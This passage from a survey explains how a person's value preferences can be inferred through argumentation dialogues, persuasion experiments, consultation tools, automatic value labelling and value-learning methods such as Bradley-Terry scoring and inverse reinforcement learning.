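Because replies can contain errors like these, the questioner should not remove an ordering as soon as a reply contradicts it. After one reply accepting c, the three orderings with economics above traffic should each have a 30% probability, and the other three about 3.3% each. Asking one question per pair and trusting every reply would find the right ordering of three values only about 76% of the time.

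Asking about each pair until one answer leads by two is more reliable. This takes an average of 2.4 questions per pair and gives 98.8% confidence in each result. Ordering three values then takes about 6.5 questions, and the order is right about 97% of the time.

This calculation assumes that replies are independent. A person who misunderstands an argument will probably misunderstand it again, so asking the same question twice adds little. The questioner should use a different argument that tests the same two values.

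Checking for contradictions cannot replace repeated questions. If the questioner asks about all three pairs, at least one reply will be wrong 27% of the time, but the replies will form a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, only 9% of the time. The other 18% of the time, the replies will give a consistent but wrong ordering.

### Modelling the other party's values

In many conversations, people want to reach agreement, and learning how the other person ranks values is only a means to that end. They usually choose the argument the other person seems most likely to accept. This slows learning about those values, because a reply the speaker can predict with 90% confidence provides, on average, less than half as much information as one that is equally likely to be acceptance or rejection.

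Which argument comes first can decide whether two parties agree. In an example from Black and Atkinson's *Agreeing what to do*, two software agents discuss a single action. Ag1 ranks four values in the order v3, v1, v4, v2, and Ag2 ranks them v2, v1, v4, v3. Ag1 knows one argument for the action, promoting v2, and one against it, based on v1. Ag2 knows two arguments for the action, one promoting v3 and the other v4.

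If they pooled all four arguments, both would accept the action, Ag1 because of v3 and Ag2 because of v2. But Ag2 happens to put forward the argument from v4. Ag1 ranks v1 above v4, so it replies with its objection. Ag2 ranks v1 above both v4 and v3, so it gives up the action and the dialogue fails. If Ag2 had begun with the argument from v3, Ag1 would have agreed at once.

To avoid such failures, Black and Atkinson, in *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, gave each agent a model of the other. The model assigns every value a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the agent believes it is the other's winning value. A winning value is one promoted by an argument for some action that the other agent would accept, given all the arguments that both of them know. An agent has at most one winning value for a given goal, which need not be the value it ranks highest. When an agent has several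 arguments to choose from, it uses the one whose value has the highest number.

After an agent argues for an action on the basis of a value v, and the other agent does not immediately agree, it lowers the number for v. The size of the reduction depends on which arguments it has yet to use:

| Other arguments for an action based on v | Arguments against any action | Change to the number for v |
|---|---|---|
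| none left | none left | set to 0 |
| none left | some left | subtract 0.4 |
| some left | none left | subtract 0.2 |
| some left | some left | subtract 0.1 |

The other agent could reject the proposal even if v is its winning value, because it may object to that particular action but accept another that promotes v. It may also prefer a different action for now, one the first agent could still defeat with an objection it hasn't used. Black and Atkinson conclude that v cannot be the winning value once the first agent has no more arguments for actions that promote v and no more objections to the action the other agent prefers.

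This conclusion is too strong, because it leaves out arguments that only the other agent knows. Suppose Ag1 suggests an Italian restaurant because it is cheap, and has no other arguments. Ag2 thinks the Italian restaurant is too far away and ranks distance above cost, so it suggests a Chinese restaurant, also because it is cheap. Cost is Ag2's winning value, and Ag2 has just argued from it, but the rule sets Ag1's number for cost to 0. Black and Atkinson do say the mechanism is incomplete. It has no way to raise a number, and they suggest refining the size of the reductions through experiments.

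Their example is about what to do on Saturday. Ag1 ranks company first, then distance, variety and money, and Ag2 has the reverse ranking. Ag1 initially thinks company is Ag2's most likely winning value (1), followed by distance (0.9), then variety and money (0.8 each).

Ag1 first suggests a restaurant, for the company. Ag2 objects that it is too far, and Ag1 lowers company to 0.8. Ag1 then suggests a picnic because it is nearby. Ag2 objects that they did that recently, and Ag1 lowers distance to 0.7. (Under the published rule it should fall to 0, since Ag1 has no other argument from distance.) Ag1 then argues that a picnic is cheap, and Ag2 agrees.

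An observer could learn more from this exchange than Ag1's model records. Ag2 accepts the picnic on grounds of money despite its objection about variety, so it must rank money above variety. If the two objections are the only ones it has, it must also rank variety above distance, and distance above company. Together, these preferences identify one of the 24 possible orderings. The model keeps only a number for each value, which helps Ag1 choose its next argument but does not record these comparisons.

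Ag1's arguments are poor evidence of its own values. It ranks money last, but wins agreement by appealing to money because it thinks money might matter to Ag2. A persuader's arguments may reveal more about what they think the listener values than about what they value themselves.

### Whether modelling the other party helps

Black and Atkinson prove that a dialogue will end in agreement if there is an action both agents would accept after pooling their arguments, and if at some point in the dialogue one agent accepts that action and knows the other's winning value.

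Two agents may agree on an action that is not the best one. In one example, each agent knows an objection to the same action, and the other agent would find that objection decisive. Neither raises its objection, because each ranks the value behind its own objection last. They agree on the action, although both would reject it and accept a different one if they knew all the arguments.

Black and Bentley (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, tested this kind of dialogue in 1.8 million simulated runs. They varied the number of values and actions from 2 to 10 and gave each agent a random value ordering and half of a random set of arguments. They compared the dialogue with a simpler method in which the agents exchange no arguments and look for an action that both already accept.

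The simpler method failed more than half the time, while up to 90% of dialogues ended in agreement, depending on the settings. Black and Bentley also scored each outcome by whether the agents would still accept it if they knew all the arguments, and the simpler method scored higher than the dialogue in fewer than 3% of runs.

These results favour exchanging arguments, but they do not show that modelling the listener helps. Black and Bentley describe the agents as putting forward any suitable argument and do not mention a model of the listener. They also question whether their random scenarios resemble real disputes, in which arguments against an action may be less common than arguments for it.

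### When to speak and when to stay silent

Under Dunne and Bench-Capon's rule, a speaker runs FIND AUDIENCE on the arguments he wants accepted and stays silent if they are already the accepted set under a value ordering he is willing to hold. Otherwise, he first looks for a new argument that would be accepted along with them. If there is none, he looks for one that he does not want accepted but that would make the accepted set exactly the arguments he wants.

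The rule matters because the other parties may stop talking at any moment, leaving him with the arguments put forward so far. He should therefore speak only if he would be satisfied with the result if the dialogue ended there.

In the tax example, the argument for a tax rise and the argument from enterprise attack each other. A speaker who wants only the argument for the rise accepted, and is willing to put equality first, should stay silent. If he is unwilling, he needs another argument, such as evidence that high earners do not work less when taxes go up. This defeats the argument from enterprise, so the case for the rise stands whichever value he puts first.

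A speaker who ranks every value gains nothing by adding an argument he does not want accepted. If the arguments he wants are the accepted set after the addition, they successfully attack every other argument, and they would still do so without the addition. They were therefore already the accepted set under the same ordering, and under the rule he would have stayed silent.

An observer who knows what the speaker wants can use the rule to infer from his silence how he ranks his values. If a speaker follows the rule and says nothing about the tax rise, he is willing to put equality above enterprise. If he offers the evidence about high earners instead, he is probably unwilling. Real speakers also keep quiet because they are tired or polite, so an observer should give silence less weight than an explicit reply.

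### Experiments that learn a person's concerns

Researchers have also built systems that learn what matters to people and use this to choose arguments. Hadoux and Hunter (2019) did this in *Comfort or safety?* with arguments about cycling to work. Instead of values, they use concerns, which are anything important to a person, such as health or saving time. A concern helps the system choose which argument to present but, unlike a value in a VAF, does not determine which attacks succeed.

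Hadoux and Hunter collected 51 arguments from the web and chose eight concerns: time, fitness, health, environment, personal economy, city economy, safety and comfort. They asked 18 people which concern each argument involved. These people agreed moderately well (kappa 0.53, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement).

Another 49 people compared the concerns in pairs. For each pair, they could prefer one, call the two equal or call them incomparable. Hadoux and Hunter could identify the most important concern or concerns for only 22 of these people. The other 27 gave answers with too many cycles, ties or incomparable pairs.

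Those 27 people may still have had settled rankings. Someone with a fixed ranking of eight concerns who compared all 28 pairs and got 10% of them wrong would give answers free of cycles only about 12% of the time. Hadoux and Hunter did not ask people to repeat their comparisons, which would have helped to separate mistakes from real uncertainty.

The same 49 people also chose the most persuasive reply to each of six arguments. Hadoux and Hunter found that these choices mostly matched the concerns people had said they preferred. However, a person can find one reply the most persuasive without accepting it, so this result supports using concerns to choose arguments more than using them to predict which arguments people will accept.

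To avoid asking each new user about every pair, Hadoux and Hunter trained decision trees, which predict an answer through a series of simple tests, such as checking a person's occupation or score on a short personality questionnaire. The trees' average error was 0.18, compared with 0.37 for guesses made in proportion to how often each answer occurred. But for 17 of the 22 pairs the system needed, the trees made the same prediction for everyone, so the system relied mainly on general preferences and adapted to the individual on only five pairs.

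In the final experiment, 99 British commuters who neither walked nor cycled to work talked to a chatbot that argued they should cycle. The chatbot chose arguments according to predicted concerns for 50 commuters and at random for 49. The commuters picked their objections from a menu. Before and after the conversation, they rated their belief that they should cycle to work on a scale from −5 to 5.

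| Result | Arguments chosen by concern | Arguments chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Belief increased | 26% | 22% |
| Belief decreased | 12% | 24% |
| Average change | 0.33 | −0.06 |

Most people in both groups did not change their belief at all. The clearest difference is that fewer people turned against cycling when the system took account of their concerns.

Hadoux and Hunter report that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.035). However, their test treats the results of the concern-based group as exact expected values, ignoring chance variation among those 50 people. An ordinary chi-squared test on the same numbers, which allows for chance in both groups, gives p ≈ 0.27. A difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance, so the experiment is at best weak evidence that the method works.

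Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, added a model of which arguments the user believes. They illustrate the difference between beliefs and concerns with a student who is reluctant to give up smoking. The student may believe that quitting would cause weight loss or weight gain. The concern is the same in both cases, but an adviser needs to know which the student believes. Their system uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many ways the conversation could continue and picks the move that does best on average.

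Hadoux and colleagues report that this system was more persuasive than a baseline that ignored both beliefs and concerns. This comparison does not isolate how much knowing the user's concerns contributed.

Both systems use data about people to predict what users will do, rather than computing accepted sets. Hadoux and colleagues explain that, in some studies, the formal rules of acceptance predicted people's judgements rather poorly. A questioner who relies on those rules to predict replies should estimate the error rate from real answers, since 10% may be too low.

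## Checking that a reply really shows a value preference

A person can answer carefully and still mislead an observer about their values. In the city development project, someone who rejects the rain garden may seem to rank traffic above sustainability, because the only argument against the garden is that drivers would circle the streets looking for a space. The person may actually doubt that a rain garden does any good, or may be thinking of the nearby shops. Repeating the question won't reveal this, so the questioner has to ask for the reason.

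### Five other reasons for rejecting an argument

A practical argument leads from the present circumstances through an action and a goal to a value, and a listener might dispute any of these steps. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 17 critical questions about the steps, which they use to generate counterarguments. A questioner can also put them to someone who has just rejected an argument:

| Why the person rejects the garden | Follow-up question | Critical question behind it |
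|---|---|---|
| They dispute the facts: the street never floods | Does the street flood now? | Are the circumstances as described? |
| They doubt the consequence: the garden would soon clog | Would the garden stop the flooding? | Would the action have the stated consequences? |
| They see a different value at stake: the garden is only decoration | What would the garden be good for? | Does the goal promote the stated value? |
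| They know an argument not yet stated: the shops would lose customers | Would the garden make anything else worse, or is there a better way to get the same benefit? | Does the action harm another value, rule out a better action or have an alternative? |
| They see several values in one argument: circling cars also burn fuel | Does anything besides the traffic bother you about drivers circling? | Does a side effect harm the very value that the action should promote? |

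A person who disputes the facts or doubts the consequence has shown nothing about their values. Such an objection promotes truth, so it defeats the argument for the garden under all six orderings of the project's three values. The questioner can ask whether the person would accept the garden if it worked. If so, they rank sustainability above traffic, the opposite of what their first reply suggested.

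A person who sees the garden as decoration has at most ranked traffic above beauty. The questioner needs a different argument to test sustainability.

Unstated arguments are harder to deal with because the questioner doesn't know what to ask about. If the person is also worried about the shops, they will accept the garden only if they rank sustainability first. They will reject it under four of the six orderings, one of which (economics, then sustainability, then traffic) ranks sustainability above traffic.

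If circling cars also burn fuel, the objection to the garden concerns sustainability as well as traffic. Someone who cares only about sustainability could then reject the garden.

Acceptance needs the same checks. A person may accept the garden because they expect drivers to take the bus, in which case they have not had to choose between sustainability and traffic. Or they may like the garden because it would attract shoppers.

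It makes sense to ask about facts first, since a person's values explain only the disagreement that remains once the facts are settled. The questioner can then repeat the comparison, asking the person to suppose that the garden would stop the flooding, that drivers would circle for ten minutes and that nothing else would change. Even then, the person may have reasons they don't mention. In the experiment reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), people judged arguments using personal knowledge that they did not always disclose, and they sometimes interpreted the statements and the relations between them differently from how the researchers intended.

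### How the same reply can fit different values

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the critical questions with a debate about road deaths in Britain. The government can install speed cameras, educate motorists or do nothing. Cameras would save lives but intrude on privacy, which counts as a loss of freedom in the model. Education would save lives without intruding on privacy but would cost the government more. Compliance with the speed limits is another value in the debate.

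Suppose that compliance ranks last, and that everyone expects motorists to slow down and fewer people to die as a result. The framework then gives these results for the other three values:

| Order of values, highest first | Policy |
|---|---|
| life, freedom, budget | education |
| life, budget, freedom | education |
| freedom, life, budget | education |
| budget, life, freedom | cameras |
| budget, freedom, life | neither |
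| freedom, budget, life | neither |

When life ranks first, the arguments for cameras and for education both survive, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon favour education because it doesn't sacrifice any privacy. They also say that an audience with the last ordering in the table would choose education. But in their framework, the argument from cost defeats the argument for education whenever budget ranks above life.

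Someone who rejects cameras may still rank life above freedom. Five of the six orderings lead to rejecting cameras, but only three of those rank freedom above life. Under the other two, the person puts life first and rejects cameras because they have noticed a better way to protect it. Asking about alternatives would reveal this.

Beliefs also change what acceptance shows. Someone who supports cameras and expects motorists to slow down ranks life above freedom. Someone who expects motorists to go on speeding can support cameras only for the sake of the budget, presumably because of the fines. That person ranks budget above freedom and hasn't shown how they rank life. To tell the two supporters apart, the questioner needs the seventeenth critical question, whether other people might act so as to produce a different result. Atkinson and Bench-Capon added it after they had published the first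 sixteen.

A well-chosen second case can sometimes replace the follow-up question. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the division or refuses it, which leaves both with nothing. Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite a report that about half of responders reject offers below 30%. In their model, a responder may do this because they rank equality above money, or because the offer insults them and they rank their own contentment above money. An offer of more than half separates these motives because it is unequal but not insulting. Only a responder who ranks equality above both players' money would refuse it.

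### Consultation tools

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *PARMENIDES*, describe a website that puts questions of this kind to the public. A government sets out its case for a policy, and citizens say which parts they dispute. The example is the 2003 debate over whether Britain should go to war with Iraq.

They had first written a program in which users chose their own moves. It covered 15 kinds of attack on a position, or 34 when they counted the variants. Their evaluation of that program found that casual users still had many problems, and that picking the right move was almost as hard as putting the objection into words. Parmenides therefore leads everyone through a fixed series of screens, on which users:

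1. say whether they reject any of the values behind the policy;
2. say whether the expected results would promote those values, and whether the policy would also damage them;
3. say whether the policy would have those results;
4. suggest other ways to achieve the same results;
5. say whether the description of the present situation is right.

A user who rejects all the values leaves at the first of these screens, because there is too little common ground for a debate. The screen about results has a "Not applicable" option because someone who thinks Iraq has no weapons of mass destruction can't sensibly agree or disagree that an invasion would remove them. Without that option, the government might mistake a dispute about the facts for a doubt about the policy's effects.

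At the end, users can build their own position by entering up to six facts, an action, up to six consequences and up to six reasons why those consequences are desirable. The program stores the answers in a database, so the government can see which steps of its argument users support.

Parmenides is good at finding reasons for rejection that don't depend on how someone ranks values. It is less good at finding value preferences, because users never compare two values on any of its five screens. The objection that the policy harms some other value comes up only if users go on to write their own position. Users who accept the policy at the start go straight to a farewell screen, so the program doesn't record whether they accepted it for the stated reason. Atkinson and colleagues deliberately left out the reply "I agree, but for different reasons", since it does not count against the policy. That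 is sensible in a consultation, but anyone inferring values would need to include that reply.

Later tools analyse the answers further. The Parmenides forum uses argumentation frameworks to draw diagrams of the opinions users submit. Its successor, the Structured Consultation Tool, also lets users make proposals and automatically criticises them using the critical questions.

### Arguments that promote several values

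Follow-up questions often reveal that a person sees more than one value in an argument, which a VAF can't represent. Kaci and van der Torre (2008) extend VAFs to allow this in *Preference-based argumentation*. They read "economics ranks above sustainability" as a preference for the set of arguments that promote economics over the set that promote sustainability. They then have to work out how individual arguments compare.

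The value ordering alone does not determine how arguments rank. An argument can promote both economics and sustainability, and it can't rank above itself. Preferring economics therefore can't mean that every argument promoting economics ranks above every argument promoting sustainability. It might mean that this holds for arguments that promote only one of the two values, or that the best argument for economics ranks above the best argument for sustainability. Kaci and van der Torre allow several kinds of preference and use default rules to complete the ranking. Minimal specificity ranks each argument as high as the stated preferences permit, and maximal specificity ranks it as low as they permit.

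Suppose a person ranks arguments that promote only economics above arguments that promote only sustainability. A shopping centre would bring in money, a rain garden would help the environment, and a farmers' market would do both. The preference ranks the shopping centre above the garden but doesn't determine the market's rank. Minimal specificity puts the market level with the shopping centre, so an attack on the market from the garden fails. Maximal specificity puts the market level with the garden, so the same attack succeeds. Two people with the same value ordering could therefore give opposite replies about the market.

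Kaci and van der Torre also prove that a set of attacks, together with preferences between arguments, determines which attacks succeed, but that the successful attacks do not determine the original attacks and preferences. If x defeats y but y does not defeat x, it may be that the two attack each other and the person prefers x, or that only x attacks y and the person has no preference. An observer can tell these cases apart by asking whether y counts against x.

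Bodanza and Freidin (2023), in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, give a simpler rule: an attack fails only if the target promotes some value that ranks above every value the attacker promotes. If the garden promotes both sustainability and economics and its attacker concerns only traffic, a person accepts the garden when either value ranks above traffic. Four of the six orderings meet this condition, compared with three when the garden promotes sustainability alone. If the garden promotes only sustainability and the attacker concerns both economics and traffic, a person accepts the garden only when sustainability comes first, as it does in two orderings.

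They also define a numerical version, in which an argument's strength is the sum, over all values, of how far it promotes each value multiplied by that value's importance to the audience. Suppose someone gives life 10 points, property 6 and privacy 5. An argument that fully promotes property and privacy has a strength of 11, so it withstands an attack from an argument that promotes only life, and the person accepts it even though life is their highest value. If people add values together in this way, an observer can't infer from such a reply that any single value outranks another.

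### Do people judge arguments as VAFs predict?

Bodanza and Freidin then tested VAFs on people. In their first experiment, 64 students at a university in Argentina read a version of the insulin dilemma in which Martina takes insulin from Carla's house. They considered the need, ownership and replacement arguments from the Hal and Carla dilemma, with replacement reworded to mean that Martina can take the insulin if she replaces it afterwards. A fourth argument, poverty, was that she doesn't have to replace it, because she could take it to save her life even if she were too poor to compensate Carla.

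The researchers compared the answers with one of Bench-Capon's frameworks for the dilemma. In that framework, the need and poverty arguments promote life, while the ownership and replacement arguments promote property. Poverty attacks replacement, replacement attacks ownership, and ownership attacks need.

In this framework, a person accepts need and poverty under any value ordering. If life ranks above property, poverty defeats replacement, so ownership survives, but its attack on need fails. If property ranks higher, replacement survives and defeats ownership. An observer would therefore infer the ordering from whether the person accepts ownership or replacement.

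The students' answers would have misled that observer. Twenty students chose need and replacement as the winning arguments, and 15 chose replacement alone. According to the framework, all 35 should rank property above life, but none said so. Among those who chose both arguments, 60% said life was more important, as did 22% of those who chose only replacement. The rest said the two values were equally important. Only 1% of the students supported the poverty argument, which is acceptable under every value ordering.

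One reason is that the students saw other values in the arguments. Only one of them linked replacement to property alone, while 38% linked it to life alone, 31% to both and 30% to neither. Bodanza and Freidin suggest that some may have linked it to life because it defends the argument from need. The students also did not always see attacks as expected. In a third of the 238 cases where they reported that one argument defeated another, they did not regard the two as incompatible.

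Unstated arguments probably explain the rejection of poverty. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 62 students whether an important argument was missing. Nineteen added arguments or comments, and 11 of these objected to poverty or said that Martina must replace the insulin. One wrote that Carla's life would be in danger if she also ran out of insulin. The dilemma about Hal and Carla includes a similar argument about danger, but the version given to the students left it out.

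The researchers also tried to predict which arguments each student would accept, using the student's own account of the defeats, the values promoted and their relative importance:

| Basis of the prediction | Correct, experiment 1 | Correct, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| VAF | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| Defeats only, ignoring values | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| Values only, ignoring defeats | 71.9% | 62.9% |

The differences in the first experiment are small, and the confidence intervals overlap. The VAF figures leave out students who linked any argument to more than one value, which reduced the second sample to 45. Predictions from values alone did worse in the second experiment, perhaps because students rated each value's importance separately on a ten-point scale instead of comparing the two values directly.

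None of these methods did well. If the percentages count the four arguments separately, as they appear to, predicting that every student would accept need and replacement and reject the others would have done better, with 75% accuracy in the first experiment and about 73% in the second. The comparison is a little unfair because this rule relies on knowing the overall results, but it shows that the models captured little of how the students differed.

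Bodanza and Freidin conclude from their four experiments that people's acceptance of arguments follows the importance of the values promoted more closely than it follows any pattern of attacks. They also found that people adjust how important they consider values depending on which conclusion they favour. When this happens, a value ordering inferred from someone's replies may result from the conclusion they wanted, rather than being their reason for it.

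These results are a reason for caution about the cycle of A5, A6 and A7, where accepting A6 reveals an ordering only because A5 defeats A7. Rahwan and colleagues, whose work Bodanza and Freidin review, found that people accept an argument again once something defeats its attacker, but less strongly than if nothing had attacked it. A questioner should therefore prefer arguments like the one for the rain garden, where the reply depends on a single attack, and should ask whether the person sees that attack.

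### Choices and reasons in a Dutch energy survey

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, studied what happens when people's reasons don't match their choices. They used a survey that the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân ran in April and May 2020 to help plan its energy policy. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options and could explain in writing why they gave points to an option. Of these participants, 876 wrote a total of 3,229 explanations, or motivations.

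Four annotators had identified 18 values in the motivations. Liscio and colleagues kept five that came up often: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 motivations for that option mentioned it:

| Option | Average points | Relevant values |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | all five |
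| Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | all five |
| The market decides | 9.39 | cost-effectiveness, leadership, cooperation |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | cost-effectiveness, nature |
| Energy storage | 12.96 | cost-effectiveness, nature, self-determination |
| Becoming a major energy supplier | 4.71 | cost-effectiveness, nature, cooperation |

They started with this table for every participant and compared five ways of estimating how that person ranks the values:

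- Choices only (C). Each value scores the total points that the person gave to the options it is relevant to.
- Motivations only (M). Each value scores one point for every motivation that mentions it.
- Tie-breaking (TB). If two values are level and the person's motivations mention only one of them, that one ranks higher.
- Motivations over choices (MC). If a motivation mentions one value, but the ranking so far puts an unmentioned value above it, the method treats the unmentioned value as irrelevant to that option for this person and recalculates the scores.
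- Motivations compared with one another (MO). If a person supports one option for the sake of leadership and another for the sake of self-determination, the method removes each value from the option for which the person gave the other.

Suppose someone gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points, in the order of the table. Based on these choices alone, cost-effectiveness scores 100, cooperation 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30. The person explains their 30 points for the market by mentioning only leadership. This conflicts with the ranking, which puts cost-effectiveness and cooperation above leadership. MC removes both values from the market option, so cost-effectiveness falls to 70 and cooperation to 50. This one motivation has brought cost-effectiveness level with nature and moved cooperation from second place to fourth, behind leadership.

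The printed algorithm for MC mistakenly omits a check for whether the higher-ranked value also appears in the motivation. If someone mentions both cost-effectiveness and leadership, the algorithm would remove cost-effectiveness even though the person gave it as a reason.

MC and MO are based on a view that Liscio and colleagues take from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that someone who values a thing treats it as a reason when deciding what to do. Liscio and colleagues infer that if values influenced a person's choice, those values should appear in the person's explanation of it. This assumption is reasonable for considered answers but weaker for short survey comments, in which people may leave out whatever seems obvious to them.

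To test the methods, two evaluators who knew the survey read a sample of participants' choices and motivations and judged which of two values each participant ranked higher. They made 1,047 comparisons, and Liscio and colleagues removed the "I do not know" answers, which left 766. The evaluators agreed in only 122 of the 269 cases where both had judged the same pair (45%, kappa 0.25).

Across those 122 cases, applying MO, then MC, then TB matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as using choices alone. M and MC also did much better than choices alone, while MO by itself did slightly worse. The combination was only slightly better than M, so most of the improvement came from reading what people wrote.

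Choices alone did badly partly because of how the method scores values. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so it scores 100 for everybody who spends all their points. No other value can score more, so nobody's choices could show that they ranked cost-effectiveness low. An argument that is acceptable under every ordering has the same problem.

The evaluators' judgements are also an imperfect test, because the evaluators read the same motivations that the better methods used and nobody asked the participants how they ranked the values. Leadership, for example, ranked last or joint last on average when inferred from people's choices, and first when inferred from their motivations. But 349 of its 458 mentions were in support of the option called "The municipality takes the lead". Some participants may have repeated the option's wording without ranking leadership above everything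 else.

### Choosing whom to ask again

A person's choices can conflict with their motivations because software has misread a motivation or because the person really is inconsistent. Liscio and colleagues propose first asking the person whether the software has understood them. If it has, the person can reconsider, then change their choices or add to their reasons.

Questioning everyone would be too much work, so they select the people whose rankings from C and M differ most. To measure the difference, they score each pair of values and add up the scores. A pair scores 0 if the rankings agree, 1 if only one ranking ties the two values, and 2 if the rankings put them in opposite orders. Five values make ten pairs, so the maximum is 20. The average in the survey was 8.0.

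They simulated this strategy using the labels that annotators had already given the motivations. They first trained a language model, RobBERT, to recognise the five values using the labelled motivations of 10% of the participants. At each of five further steps, they used the strategy to select another 39 people, about 5%, and added their labelled motivations to the training data. The researchers compared this with choosing people at random and with choosing the motivations for which the model's predictions were least certain.

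The strategy did not clearly beat either alternative. With all three methods, the model came close to its best performance after learning from about 30% of the motivations. At about 15%, choosing the least certain motivations gave slightly worse value rankings than the other two methods, but Liscio and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a conclusion.

The measure may be partly to blame, because it counts silence as disagreement. If a person's motivations mention none of the five values, M ranks them all equally. If their choices then rank the five without ties, the distance is 10, above the average, although nothing they wrote contradicts their choices. Liscio and colleagues noticed that the strategy tended to pick people who had written little. Counting only the pairs that the two rankings reverse would direct the follow-up questions to people whose motivations contradict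 their choices.

### Labelling values automatically

A system that reads people's reasons at this scale needs software to label the values in them. According to *EAVIT* (2025), Kiesel and colleagues established this as a research task in 2022 with about 5,000 arguments that people had labelled with values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory. The theory treats values as guiding principles that each person ranks by importance.

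Even human labellers find some value distinctions difficult. In *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots* (2018), people labelled arguments that others had put forward. Agreement on the broad value fell below 60% for only two of 120 arguments, but people often disagreed about finer distinctions, such as family versus responsibility or relaxation versus comfort. An observer can therefore label broad values more reliably, but learns less about how someone ranks the narrower ones.

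Software makes more mistakes. The Dutch model had an F1 score of 0.64, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true labels it finds. If both rates are about 0.64, roughly one label in three is wrong and the model misses about one value in three. Two English models scored 0.65. An inference from a reply needs the right value for both the argument and its attacker. If each label has a 64% chance of being right and the errors are independent, both are right about 41% of the time.

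The effect on people's rankings was smaller in the energy survey, because the combined method also uses their choices and draws on several motivations. Rankings based on the model's labels differed from those based on human labels by an average of 1.88 out of 20, about the same as reversing one pair of values. The standard deviation was 2.88, so the model's mistakes must have affected some people's rankings much more than others'.

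Researchers have since tried to improve on this with larger sets of values and large language models. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) has models decide separately whether each of 19 Schwartz values appears in a political text, and gives some versions relevant outside knowledge. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses the same 19 values and also tests whether training a model on the relationships between them helps. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Adding this arrangement to the training changed the average F1 score across values by only 0.0025, which could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Another way of using the circle reduced the score by 0.128.

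For now, the safest check on an automatic label is to show it to the person and ask whether it is the value they had in mind, as Liscio and colleagues propose. The person can then correct the label before the system infers how they rank that value.

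## Comparison with preference elicitation in value learning

Besides argumentation dialogue, most ways for a machine to find out what people value belong to value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from their choices, comparisons or statements. Value learning systems usually produce numbers instead of a ranking. For example, a system might estimate that a driver gives speed twice as much weight as fuel economy, and use this to predict her route. Weights show how much of one value a person would give up for a certain amount of another, which a value ordering cannot express.

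### Scores from pairwise comparisons

Many value learning systems ask people to choose between two options at a time. They often interpret the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option x a score s(x) and assumes that a person chooses a over b with probability

P(a over b) = exp(s(a)) / (exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b))).

If the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either option. If one option scores one point more, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores three points more, they choose it 95% of the time. The system looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

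To learn about values, the system has to connect these scores with values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt et al., 2026) does this with a weighted sum. In its example, a short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a slightly slower motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The scores are negative because they measure the time and fuel a trip uses. For a driver who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. She prefers the motorway, although the city route is better on efficiency, whereas a value ordering with efficiency at the top would predict that she prefers the city route.

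The two totals are close, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives her only a 55% chance of taking the motorway on any one trip. An observer would therefore learn little from seeing her drive through the city once. The formula handles error better than the flat 10% error rate used earlier for replies to arguments, which gives a reply about a close call as much weight as a reply about an obvious one.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that weights depend on the units of measurement. If time were measured in units ten times smaller, the weight for efficiency would have to be ten times smaller to give the same predictions. Calling one value "twice as important" as another is therefore meaningful only for a given choice of scales.

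### Values inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning needs no questions. The system observes what a person does and looks for a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, under which that behaviour would earn the highest total. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use it to find a person's value weights:

1. Start with arbitrary weights.
2. Work out how someone with those weights would behave.
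3. Compare how often that imaginary person and the real one take each action in each situation.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and repeat.

The system must first learn from experts how far each action promotes each value. The experts compare pairs of action sequences and judge how much better one is than the other for a given value. If the score for a value is a weighted sum of p features of an action, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen sequences are enough in the best case. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the score has this form or which sequences to choose, so the system needs many more sequences.

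The method assumes that the relevant values are already known, that everyone understands them in much the same way, and that people choose rationally according to a weighted sum in which no value counts negatively. A VAF also requires a list of values and agreement on which value each argument promotes, but it doesn't require a measure of how strongly the argument promotes it.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In one, a firefighter weighs saving as many lives as possible against following good professional practice. In the other, drivers choose routes through 714 road segments based on Shanghai's network. The simulated people choose using the same kind of weighted sum the system looks for. These tests can show whether the method recovers the right weights, but not whether real people decide this way, which the researchers leave for future work.

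Behaviour also reveals little about how a person ranks the options they never take. If someone always chooses a when b and c are available, their choices do not show whether they prefer b or c, but a questioner can ask them.

### Selected questions and open questions

An active learning system chooses its next question based on what it expects to learn from the answer, much as a questioner in an argumentation dialogue looks for the argument that best divides the remaining orderings. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) applies this approach with a language model, which lists ten features that might matter to a person. A separate calculation picks pairwise comparisons between options with two features each.

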